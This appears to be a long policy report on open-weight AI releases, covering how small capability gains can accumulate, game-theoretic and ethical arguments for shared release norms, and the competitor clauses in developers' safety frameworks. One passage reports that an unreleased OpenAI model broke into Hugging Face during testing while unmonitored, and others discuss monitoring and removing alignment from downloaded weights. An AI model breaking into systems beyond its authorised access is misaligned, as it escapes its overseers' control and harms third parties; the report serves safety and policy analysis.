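OpenAI compared gpt-oss with what was already available and made the most detailed public case of any open-weight release that the added risk was small. But gpt-oss-120b did not raise the open-weight record for general capability. It scores 140.69 on Epoch AI's index, below both R1-0528 and Qwen3 Thinking, which Alibaba had released 11 days earlier.

Z.ai, by contrast, stressed GLM-5.2's advance over existing models, advertising it as "the strongest open-source model" on standard coding tests. CAISI found that Z.ai had reported no results of its own for cyber ability, safeguards or the model's resistance to hijacking by hidden instructions.

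Z.ai has paid some attention to the issue, since it and Concordia AI jointly wrote the risk framework by Tse and colleagues. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it held back the weights while it completed safety work, according to Abdullahi in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Epoch AI listed GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model by mid-October, so the delay apparently lasted two months at most.

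GLM-5.3 also shows why the gain measured on a model's release day can understate what its weights make possible later. In its announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai attributes every improvement to further training of the same base model it used for GLM-5.2. Outsiders with enough skill and computing power might have achieved some of that improvement by further training the GLM-5.2 weights they already had.

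The Centre for Future Generations says that DeepSeek and Alibaba followed gpt-oss within weeks with models of similar capability, without presenting comparable evaluations. This timing is more accurate for DeepSeek, which released V3.2-Exp eight weeks after gpt-oss. Qwen3-Max, the strongest Alibaba model on Epoch AI's list from the two months after gpt-oss, was available only through an API, and Qwen3 Thinking came out before gpt-oss. The Centre does not name any model, so it may have meant a smaller one from Alibaba.

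In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper describes a review of recent popular open-weight models that found little consistent, reliable reporting of what their developers do about safety. This supports the Centre's point about missing evaluations but doesn't settle it for these two companies, which may have run tests and kept the results private.

Governments have run some of the missing tests. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July 2026, three weeks after the weights came out. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. The institutes could warn about the model's abilities while Moonshot could still withhold the weights, but Moonshot released them.

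Most of these developers published no tests or reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether they justified a release by pointing to the previous one. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy makes comparison with the strongest open-weight model a formal part of its decisions, but the policy came after every release in the table.

### Following the closed frontier

The data best fit the idea that open-weight models follow closed ones. For every open-weight record in the table, a closed model had reached the same score between one and seven and a half months earlier. The two large jumps also fit this pattern. R1 arrived five weeks after o1, which had raised the closed record by six points. Kimi K3 cut the closed leader's advantage over the best open-weight model from 10.5 points to about five.

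A cascade explains those jumps less well. If developers had limited themselves to increases they could call slight, R1 and Kimi K3 should have been hard to publish. The nine smaller gains are consistent with a cascade, but equally consistent with ordinary competition between companies that release models often.

It is less certain why open-weight models follow closed ones so closely. One possible reason is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at writing exploits than its general scores implied. A distilled model could gain much of a closed model's general ability but miss skills that the closed model refuses to demonstrate. If so, the lag in dangerous skills may differ from the lag on general tests, and it may change suddenly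 when a developer trains for those skills directly.

Progress in closed models also can't explain why anyone published the weights. Moonshot could have matched GPT-5.4 Pro and kept Kimi K3 on its own servers. The index scores would be the same whether Moonshot had decided that one more release made little difference or had never considered the question. In both cases Kimi K3 became part of the baseline for the next developer, so danger can accumulate even if no developer argues that its own release has a negligible effect.

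## Why might stopping the accumulation take a shared norm?

A developer can see that its model will become part of the next developer's baseline and still be right that it would lose by withholding the weights. If its rivals are right to reason the same way, together they can create more danger than any of them wanted. One way to avoid this is a shared norm, a rule that each developer follows partly because it expects the others to.

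### Two developers who both judge correctly

Suppose developers A and B each have a model slightly more dangerous than anything the public can download. A developer that publishes its weights gains 3 points in users and reputation. Each developer also loses 2 points for every release, its own or the other's, through attacks on its systems and public anger at the whole industry. The figures are invented, and A's result comes first in each cell.

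| | B withholds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A withholds | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| A releases | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B withholds, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by withholding. If B releases, A gets −1 by releasing and −2 by withholding. A is therefore one point better off releasing whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So both release and get −1 each, although each would get 0 if both withheld. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Better tests wouldn't help, because neither developer has misjudged anything.

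Developers may keep withholding dangerous weights if they face the same choice again and again. A could withhold until B first releases, then release in every later round. B would gain one point once by releasing first, then lose one point in every later round, so it should keep withholding if the chance of another round is always above one half. But A's threat is to publish dangerous weights itself, and with ten developers, carrying it out would also punish the eight others that had kept withholding.

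A small change to the payoffs makes restraint much easier. Suppose developers publish weights mainly to avoid losing users to a rival's free model. Releasing is still worth 3 points if the rival has released, but only 1 if it hasn't.

| | B withholds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A withholds | 0, 0 | −2, −1 |
| A releases | −1, −2 | −1, −1 |

Now A does best by copying B. Both withhold if each expects the other to, and neither then gains by releasing, but both release if each expects the other to release. This is a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. With these numbers, A should withhold if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. If A had nine rivals, and a release by any of them did as much damage as B's, each would have to be about 93 per cent likely to withhold before A should do the same.

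The prisoner's dilemma fits recent open-weight releases better than the stag hunt does. It assumes that a developer gains by publishing even when rivals hold back. The title of best downloadable model seems valuable, since Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 with a claim of that kind, and a developer whose rivals held back could keep the title for longer. The stag hunt would fit better if one release might cause a catastrophe so severe that no developer would risk it for any commercial gain, but few developers are likely to see a slight increase in uplift over the last model that way.

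Even the prisoner's dilemma may be too optimistic a model, since it assumes that developers suffer much of the harm themselves, while most victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic would be other people. If each release took only 1 point from each developer instead of 2, both would get 1 point when both released, more than the 0 they get when both hold back. Developers would then have no common interest in a norm, and the pressure for one would have to come from outside the industry.

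### The least cautious developer sets the baseline

Williams and colleagues argue that when companies measure risk relative to their competitors, the least responsible company in effect sets the industry's standard. They think fear of a competitive disadvantage could then drive the "race to the bottom" described earlier, unless a government or regulator is able to intervene.

Even under a no-uplift rule, one developer's open-weight release can raise the limit for all the others if the baseline includes it. Suppose four developers would prefer to publish nothing that scores above 50 on a test of dangerous ability, but a fifth publishes a model that scores 70. The rule then lets the other four publish at 70 too. They could agree to exclude the fifth developer's model from the baseline, but they would then be withholding models no more dangerous than one that attackers already have.

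The race can start without a reckless company. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overrate their own safety measures and underrate their competitors'. Suppose two companies take turns matching each other's level of protection, and each underestimates the other's by 10 per cent every time. After ten adjustments, protection has fallen to about 35 per cent of its original level, although neither company meant to be less careful than the other.

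### The most optimistic developer decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that a group can take too many harmful actions even if its members aren't competing and care only about the common good. This "unilateralist's curse" arises when any one member can act for the whole group, as any developer with a dangerous model can by publishing it.

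In their model, each developer estimates the overall value of a release to the world. The estimate equals the true value plus a random error, and the developer releases if the estimate is above zero. If p is the chance that one developer mistakes a harmful release for a good one, the chance that at least one of N developers does so is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the release is moderately harmful, with a true value one standard deviation of the estimation error below zero. A single developer would wrongly approve it about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one developer releases it rises to about 50 per cent with four developers, 58 per cent with five and 82 per cent with ten. The average of the ten estimates would probably be close to the truth, but the release goes ahead if even one estimate is above zero.

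Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder is likely to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value. Sensible bidders allow for this by bidding less. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more cautious people should be when any of them can act alone. In a version of their model where good and bad initiatives are equally common, a sole decision-maker should act on any estimate of an initiative's value above zero. If there are two decision-makers, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54 standard deviations, and if there are four, only on an estimate above 1.

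Voting works better still, if the developers can communicate and will accept the result. With five developers, a majority would approve the moderately harmful release only about 3 per cent of the time, whereas it would go ahead 58 per cent of the time if each could act alone. Giving every developer a veto would make the group too cautious, because the most pessimistic one would decide. The group would reject a release as beneficial as the other is harmful 58 per cent of the time.

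These figures assume that the developers' errors are independent. Developers often use the same tests, so they may make the same mistakes. If this made ten developers equivalent to three independent ones, the chance of a harmful release would be about 40 per cent rather than 82 per cent.

Another objection, which Bostrom and colleagues raise themselves, is that many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, might never have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret US documents on the Vietnam War, if he had deferred to others with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may once have offset the curse. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses their admission to argue against them.

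One of their failures resembles a weight release more closely than Ellsberg's leak does. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two European rabbits to hunt, reportedly saying that "a few rabbits could do little harm". They multiplied into the country's most hated pest, and nobody could take them back.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Philosophers have long argued over whether people may do something harmful because their own part makes little or no difference. Glover's *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), the Polish translation of a 1975 essay, considers a scientist offered a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if nobody did such research, but knows that another candidate will otherwise take the job.

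Glover distinguishes the claim that an act makes little difference from the claim that it makes none, which people often confuse. He tests the first with a story. A hundred armed bandits enter a village, and each steals one villager's lunch. The next week they feel guilty, so instead each bandit takes one bean from every villager's bowl of 100 beans. The pleasure of eating a single bean is "below the discrimination threshold", in Glover's words, quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013). No bandit has noticeably harmed any villager, but the villagers have again lost their entire lunch.

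Glover concludes that such harms are divisible, so if 100 acts together do a noticeable harm, each does a hundredth of it. The same reasoning applies to a cascade, where an increase in danger too small for any test to detect still counts if it is one of many that together make a large difference.

Glover is more sympathetic to the claim that an act makes no difference at all. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's teaching notes on the essay, describes him as defending the view that an act isn't wrong if it changes nothing. He rejects the objection "What if everyone did that?" because a full description of the act includes the fact that someone else would otherwise do it. If every scientist took such a job only when an equally able one was ready to take it instead, the outcome would be no worse.

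But most acts change something once we include their side effects. The scientist could do useful research instead, and a public refusal might influence colleagues. Glover pays special attention to what he calls spirals, where each act makes the next more likely. When people sell a currency, for example, confidence falls and more people sell. A weight release can start a spiral if it raises the baseline or convinces other developers that restraint is pointless.

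These side effects won't always be large enough to matter. Glover admits that an obscure scientist with a family to support and no other work might have good reason to accept the job. He also doubts that people should refuse merely to avoid taking part in something wrong, since others may suffer as a result. For example, a developer that withholds a harmless duplicate of an existing model deprives honest users of it without protecting anyone.

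Glover's distinction is close to the one made by the no-uplift rule, which forbids slight increases in danger and permits exact duplicates. His argument supports this rule better than it supports one that permits any small increase, though he would still ask whether a duplicate might start a spiral.

### Harms that people do together

Derek Parfit objected to judging each act only by its own effects. In his simplest case, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither shooter made the outcome worse, given what the other did, but it is absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The two developers in the earlier example, who publish identical dangerous models on the same day, are in the same position as the two shooters.

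But Parfit did not blame everyone who contributes to a harm. In another case, one person gives a man a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. A second person can save someone else's life, but only by an act that also kills the poisoned man immediately. Parfit thought the second person should act, and that the poisoner alone would be responsible for the death, because the second person would not have acted without the poisoning. By this reasoning, a developer may do nothing wrong if it publishes a useful model only because an equally dangerous one is already public. The reasoning would not cover a developer that would have published anyway, or one whose model was slightly more dangerous.

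In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) doubts that a group's duties can settle what one member should do. Even if developers together ought to stop, a single developer still has to decide whether to stop when the others won't. Kagan also rejects assigning each person an equal share of the total harm, because that share may have nothing to do with what the person's act changed.

He looks instead at the chance that an act triggers the harm. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he sells 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 causes the farm to raise and kill 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold therefore causes, on average, the suffering of one bird.

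Releases may work the same way. Suppose one of the next 50 small increases in capability will let some group carry out an attack that kills 1,000 people, but nobody knows which one. Each release then carries a 2 per cent chance of causing the attack, or 20 expected deaths. A developer can be almost certain that its own release will do no harm and still have a strong reason to withhold it. Under Kagan's method, the developer has no such reason if an identical model is certain to appear anyway, because its release then cannot be the trigger. In that case the argument against release has to rest on Parfit's view of joint harm, or on side effects.

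Williams and colleagues explain that, in cases like the asbestos example, some legal systems drop the "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. They think a developer would be especially exposed to liability if it recognised a risk, introduced safeguards and later weakened them because a competitor had weakened its own, since it would struggle to claim the harm was unforeseeable. They raise this as a possibility, without a full legal analysis.

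The excuse also sounds bad in other dangerous work. If a laboratory were so careless that it had a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic, nobody would excuse it because another laboratory was just as careless. The analogy is stronger for accidents than for misuse, where a second identical model may add no risk. People in biosecurity do sometimes accept arguments from small added risk. Williams and colleagues note that when several laboratories already study a virus, people may consider the risk from one more to be relatively low, although those laboratories work under strict regulation that AI developers do not face.

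Another objection is that comparing one's own risk with everyone else's makes cooperation harder. Developers treat the current level of danger as beyond their control when they could agree to stop at a tolerable level. There are also only a few leading developers, so none can claim to be one among millions, as a voter or driver can.

### A norm binds only those who accept it

The strongest practical argument against restraint is that some developers will ignore the norm. Those that follow it may lose users and influence to those that don't, while attackers download someone else's model. In September 2025, Google DeepMind similarly wrote of its own safety measures that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them (quoted in Williams and colleagues).

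The release record gives this objection some support. Rivals overtook most of the recent record-holders so quickly that, if the rivals had kept to the same schedules, one developer's restraint would have caused an average delay of about six weeks. A norm that only American companies accepted would have stopped none of the 11 record-setting releases listed earlier, because they all came from Chinese developers.

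But those 11 releases came from just four companies: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. An agreement among the four could have covered every release. Other developers would then have held the record, at a lower level of capability, and would have needed to join before their models caught up.

Some people would start building the norm early by opposing releases that are only slightly dangerous, to set a precedent for worse ones. Even someone who expects the early releases to kill people could object to this strategy. Open-weight models help independent researchers study AI safety and show the public what AI can do, which may reduce the larger risk that people lose control of much more capable systems later. The models are also popular, so campaigners would be starting a hard political fight over a demand they may not fully believe in, for a precedent that might not hold when it mattered.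 They might do better to press developers to keep their existing promises and be honest about the dangers. On this view, release probably becomes harmful once models can greatly speed up AI research, or can copy themselves and keep themselves running without human help.

This is a good reason not to oppose harmless releases for the sake of a precedent. It is a weaker reason not to ask developers to agree on a rule before they need it. In a stag hunt, each side shows restraint only if it already expects the other to, and developers will struggle to form that expectation in the weeks before a dangerous release. The disagreement also depends partly on how much open-weight models help with safety, which is hard to measure.

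### What would make a norm hold

Developers would need a test that others can check. Outsiders can catch a breach more easily with open weights than with a closed model, because anyone can examine the weights, but by then they have already been released. Someone other than the developer would therefore have to run the test before release. The test would also have to be precise enough to prove a small breach, and an uplift study with 100 volunteers in each group is not that precise.

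A norm also needs enough developers to join, and biology has one encouraging example. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. Bostrom and colleagues report that the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced broadly accepted guidelines for resuming the work. But those scientists expected to wait only a few months for a meeting. Under the no-uplift rule, a developer would have to wait until someone else had published an equally dangerous model, which might never happen if every developer followed the rule.

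Finally, breaking the norm must carry a penalty. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a developer always scores one point more by releasing than by withholding, so an expected penalty of more than one point would make withholding the better choice whatever its rival did. If outsiders caught only half of all breaches, the penalty would have to be more than two points. The penalty could be lost customers, legal liability or a fine, but developers would have to believe before releasing that they would face it, because the weights can't be taken back afterward.

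## What do company policies and laws say about release now?

Developers wrote most of the rules that apply to their releases today. A company sets out its rules in a safety framework, which lists the dangerous abilities it tests for and the precautions it will take if it finds them. Several frameworks allow the company to change the requirements for its own models in response to a rival's release.

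Williams and colleagues counted 13 organisations with a published framework in October 2025. At least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. None of the four Chinese companies that set the open-weight records was among the 13. Two of the four have since partly filled this gap, Z.ai by co-writing a framework with Concordia AI and DeepSeek by issuing a policy in December 2026.

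### Six ways to count a rival

The table gives the texts that Williams and colleagues examined.

| Company and date of text | What the company compares its model with | What a rival's release can change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's highly capable system and its safeguards | The safeguards OpenAI requires |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival's system that passes one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards | The safeguards Anthropic requires |
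| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with weaker security | How well Google protects the weights from theft |
| Meta, February 2025 | A world without this particular model | Whether the model counts as a critical risk |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools, including open-weight models | How dangerous Microsoft judges the model to be |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Possibly, whether the model reaches a threshold |

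OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can relax their precautions after a rival's release, but they still rate a model as dangerous if it was dangerous before. Meta and Microsoft can change the rating itself. Suppose Microsoft finds that a model raises novices' success at some attack by 30 points over the best tools available, and treats that as a serious capability. If open-weight models improve over the following year, the same model might add only five points and get a lower rating, even though its capabilities haven't changed.

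Amazon considers whether a model gives "material" uplift beyond other public research or existing tools. Its one example of a tool is internet search, so it is unclear whether downloadable models also count. If they do, the baseline rises with each release; otherwise it stays close to a world without AI.

Google DeepMind allows itself to lower security for a model whose capabilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of public models with weaker protection. It also allows an exception if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights exceed the risks. That exception could permit a release that adds a good deal of risk if the benefits were large enough. An earlier version of the policy, from February 2025, said that Google's adoption of its safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google removed that line in September but kept the underlying argument.

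Anthropic's clause had broadened over time. Under the 2023 version, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, it could do so if a rival without equivalent safeguards had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add only a "small" amount to the risk, which is the negligible-effect argument. But it also promised that if it lowered its safeguards for this reason, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI and press the US government to regulate.

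### What has changed since October 2025

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by GovAI, where Williams and colleagues work, the new version dropped a commitment to pause if the company's safeguards fell short. Anthropic now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them. Otherwise it might fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. It therefore turned some precautions into recommendations for the whole industry, including a demanding standard for protecting weights from theft. GovAI's first reaction was rather negative, though it notes that Anthropic did not lower any precaution already in place.

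Anthropic also made a new promise to match a competitor's precautions if they are more effective and it can adopt them at similar cost. This promise could raise Anthropic's standards, unlike the 2025 clause, which let Anthropic lower them in response to a careless competitor. It would do little about a cascade of open-weight releases, because developers that publish weights have few lasting precautions that others could match. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

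In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, gives two causes: an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face during testing, and the company had found that another model, Astra, might have reached its Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The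 April 2025 text, which appears to be the latest full version, contains a clause on competitors that OpenAI may keep or drop in the rewrite.

The break-in also bears on weight releases. OpenAI was not monitoring the model responsible because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. It has since made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which takes about 20 per cent more computing. A developer that underestimated a downloadable model in the same way could not add monitoring after release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists the company's methods as model alignment, sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring. Only alignment is trained into the weights, and people who download them can train it out.

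### OpenAI's clause during a cascade

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its safeguards in an area of risk if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it.

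Suppose the High threshold in some field corresponds to a score of 60 on a test, and the best downloadable model scores 50. Other developers then publish models that score 52, 54, 56 and 58. OpenAI can keep up with this cascade without using the clause about competitors, because its framework requires safeguards only once a model reaches High.

At 60 the framework becomes much stricter, and OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model. OpenAI lists three claims it could make about malicious users: that they cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring would catch them in time, or that only trusted people have access. Once anyone can download the weights, OpenAI can no longer make the second and third claims. The first would hold only if the safeguards survived fine-tuning, which current ones generally do not. OpenAI also treats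 publishing the weights of an existing model as a change that can require a new assessment, and it tests such models with fine-tuning. Under the framework's ordinary terms, a High model would be unlikely to qualify for open release.

Suppose a rival publishes a model that scores 61. OpenAI can easily confirm the score by downloading the model and testing it. How much the remaining conditions restrain OpenAI depends on what it wants to do.

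If OpenAI runs a similar model on its own servers, the requirement to stay more protective is very weak. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90 of every 100 attempts at misuse, and the rival's published weights stop none once somebody has removed the refusals. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 10 and still be more protective than the rival. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this.

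The same requirement is harder to meet if OpenAI wants to publish weights too, because it would need some protection that stays in the weights and that the rival's model lacks. Removing dangerous material from the training data might count, since it resists tampering better than refusals do. An open release with ordinary refusals probably would not, because an attacker could remove the refusals from both models equally well. The clause therefore does not let OpenAI publish a High model simply because someone else has.

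If every developer adopted and obeyed this clause, safeguards could fall only to a level just above those of the least protective developer. That would give some protection against a race to the bottom, but a new developer with even weaker safeguards would lower the limit.

OpenAI does not say in the clause how large an increase in risk is meaningful. The phrase "overall risk" suggests the total, but the condition applies to the risk that one adjustment adds. If OpenAI made a series of adjustments as rivals advanced, each could meet the condition even if their combined increase in risk would not. Since OpenAI would have to announce the adjustments, outsiders could at least keep track of how many it had made.

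A rival's release can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. Under the framework, the company's internal safety group should consider the baseline risk from other companies' deployments when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. This instruction comes before the clause on competitors and lacks that clause's conditions. The group might therefore accept weaker safeguards because the danger already exists elsewhere, without anyone treating the decision as an adjustment that OpenAI has to announce.

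OpenAI's measure of biological and chemical capability is more stable because its baseline is fixed. In its 2026 document, a model reaches the second of three tiers if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A cascade of similar models from other developers could weaken the safeguards OpenAI requires for such a model, but could not change its tier.

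The cyber tiers have no such date. A model reaches the second tier if it removes "existing bottlenecks" that keep small organisations from scaling up their attacks. If an open-weight model has already removed a bottleneck, OpenAI could argue that the bottleneck no longer exists for the next model to remove.

### Meta's "uniquely enable" test

Meta sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has identified. A model is critical only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". This is a "but-for" test, which some courts abandon when several parties contribute to one harm.

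The test is strict about the first model that makes a catastrophe possible. Suppose an attack requires a model that scores 60, and the best model available to the attacker scores 58. If Meta builds a model that scores 60, the attack could not happen without it, so the model is critical. But if another company publishes a model that scores 60 first, the attack no longer depends on Meta's. Meta could then publish a model that scores 60, or 75, and truthfully say the attack could have happened anyway.

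The test is weaker still because real scenarios seldom become possible all at once. Suppose the yearly chance of the attack is 1 per cent with existing models, and each of 18 releases adds half a percentage point, bringing it to 10 per cent. All 18 releases pass, because an attacker might have succeeded with an earlier model, so no one could say of any release that the attack would not occur without it. Taken literally, the test would also pass a single model that raised the chance from 5 to 50 per cent.

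Meta may not take the test so literally. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how the company applies it, and a sensible assessor would surely object to the last of those releases. The result also depends heavily on how narrowly Meta describes the scenario. If it specifies an attacker with one chip and little money, an open-weight model that needs 64 chips is no substitute, so a compact model from Meta could still be uniquely enabling.

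Meta's question can identify a risk that a comparison of overall scores could miss. If an attacker could already do every step of an attack but one, and Meta's model supplied the missing step, the model would be critical even if it scored below its rivals on average, because the scenario would not occur without it.

Below the critical threshold, Meta also considers a model's benefits when it decides how to release it. A rival's release can therefore take a Meta model out of the critical category and let the model's benefits count in favour of publication. Once Meta published the weights, other companies could cite them. Microsoft would count the model among the available tools, and Google DeepMind might find that its own model was not meaningfully different from a public one. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about Meta's releases triggering lower safeguards elsewhere.

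Outsiders have little chance to check any of this. *Beyond the Binary* reports that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without publishing an assessment of them against its own framework, which does not commit the company to publishing one.

### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

The clearest recent case of a developer delaying weights on safety grounds is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, report that the company released the model in stages, citing the danger that people could use it for harm as well as good. Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered it through an API. It published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations.

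None of the competitor clauses described above would have required this sequence. The sequence kept the decision reversible for longer, since Z.ai could have closed the API if something had gone wrong. It also gave security teams a chance to use the model on their own systems before attackers could download it. That head start was worth having, since GLM-5.3 later built working attacks on several releases of Firefox.

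The delay was two months at most, though. By the earlier formula, if the model added three points of dangerous capability and no rival would have matched it for six months, publishing at once would have added 18 point-months, and publishing after two months 12. The delay removes a third of the added danger, and possibly more of the harm if defenders use the time well. It does not stop the model from becoming the next developer's baseline.

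A staged release only delays publication of the weights unless some evaluation result could lead the developer to keep them private. An evaluation that can end only in publication may still help the developer prepare for the release. Tse and colleagues recommend suspending a release that crosses a red line, so under their framework the weights might never be published.

Kimi K3 and gpt-oss were also tested before their developers published the weights. According to *Beyond the Binary*, leaving release decisions to each company means one developer can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

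### What governments require

The main official US study of open-weight releases came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Department of Commerce. In July 2024 it advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, because the evidence of marginal risk was not strong enough to justify it. It recommended that the government collect better evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. This approach allows release by default and puts the burden of proof on those who want a restriction, whereas a no-uplift rule would put it on the developer.

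President Biden had commissioned the study in a 2023 executive order, which also set reporting requirements for developers of advanced models. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. *Beyond the Binary* found that by July 2025 the United States had voluntary guidelines for managing AI risk but no enforceable framework specifically for open-weight models. It also reported that a White House adviser had spoken in favour of American leadership in such models. The administration's AI Action Plan, also published that July, encouraged developers to release open models.

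California has since gone further than the federal government. OpenAI's 2026 document is the company's official account, under the state's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. OpenAI's definition of these includes foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. OpenAI chose the tiers in the document itself, so the act makes the company explain its limits but leaves it considerable freedom in setting them.

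The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must assess and reduce it whether or not they publish the weights.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. It recognises that a developer can hardly monitor a model after publishing the weights, so it encourages precautions before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who will build on the model, according to *Beyond the Binary*. Mistral, a French company known for open-weight models, reportedly committed to the code. At the time, it had published a framework for moderating what users type into its models, but nothing about further testing for dangerous capabilities.

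The code also distinguishes security measures, such as protecting weights from theft, from safety measures, which reduce the harm a model can do. Williams and colleagues read it as allowing a company to compare its model with open models when it decides on security. A thief gains little by stealing a model no better than one he can download. They find it less clear whether a company may make the same comparison when it decides on safety measures. If it may, each open-weight release could lower the code's standard for everyone else's models. If it may not, a European regulator could object to a clause like OpenAI's.

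Chinese rules matter most for the recent record because Chinese companies made all 11 record-setting releases. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to both open and closed models. They focus more on controlling content and protecting intellectual property and users' rights than on testing for unexpected abilities. Tse and colleagues also cite recommendations from TC260, a national standards body, that developers and open-source communities work together to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify who is responsible for security. A developer could follow all of this advice and still publish a model more dangerous than any available before.

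Britain's AI Security Institute tests models, but as of July 2025 the country had no framework aimed at open weights. International agreement was even more limited. The declaration from the Paris summit of February 2025 endorsed open-source AI for the public but did not address the most advanced models, and neither Britain nor the United States signed it.

### Does any text set the limit at zero?

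None of the six companies' clauses is a no-uplift rule. Most of them allow a small increase. OpenAI rules out a "meaningful" increase, Amazon looks for "material" uplift, Google DeepMind asks whether capabilities are "meaningfully different", and Anthropic's 2025 text allowed a "small" increase. Microsoft considers marginal uplift but doesn't say how much would block a release. Meta's test allows increases of almost any size if at least one other model could also lead to the catastrophe.

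The government rules described here don't contain a no-uplift rule either. They ask developers to assess risks, document them and take precautions. Where the rules allow comparison with other models, that comparison can reduce a developer's duties. A technical standard or an unpublished company policy could still set the limit at zero.

DeepSeek's policy comes close to a no-uplift rule in one respect, because even a model that equals the strongest open-weight model needs the ethics committee's approval. But the committee can also approve a model that exceeds the strongest open-weight model.

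## What would a rule of no uplift at all demand, and what would it cost?

A limit of zero looks simpler than a limit of "meaningful" or "material" uplift, but a developer can't apply it until someone decides what to measure. Written out, the rule allows release only if

P(success with the baseline tools and the new model) − P(success with the baseline tools alone) = 0

Here P is the chance that a given attacker completes a given dangerous task, and "the new model" means the most harmful version of it that fine-tuning can produce.

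A sensible attacker can ignore a model that doesn't help, so uplift never falls below zero, and any help at all breaks the rule. A model that scores below all competing models could still break it by doing one step of an attack better than they do, or by running on cheaper hardware. Taken this strictly, the rule would permit little besides exact duplicates and much weaker models. A looser version, which would be easier to apply, permits release if the new model scores no higher on tests of dangerous capability than the best model in the baseline.

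### Uplift for whom, and at what?

Companies imagine very different attackers. Zhang collected every description of an attacker in the safety policies of twelve developers. For chemical and biological weapons, Amazon describes "a non-subject matter expert", Anthropic mentions people with an undergraduate science degree, and Microsoft includes people with doctorates. For cyberattacks, the start-up Magic describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no particular attacker.

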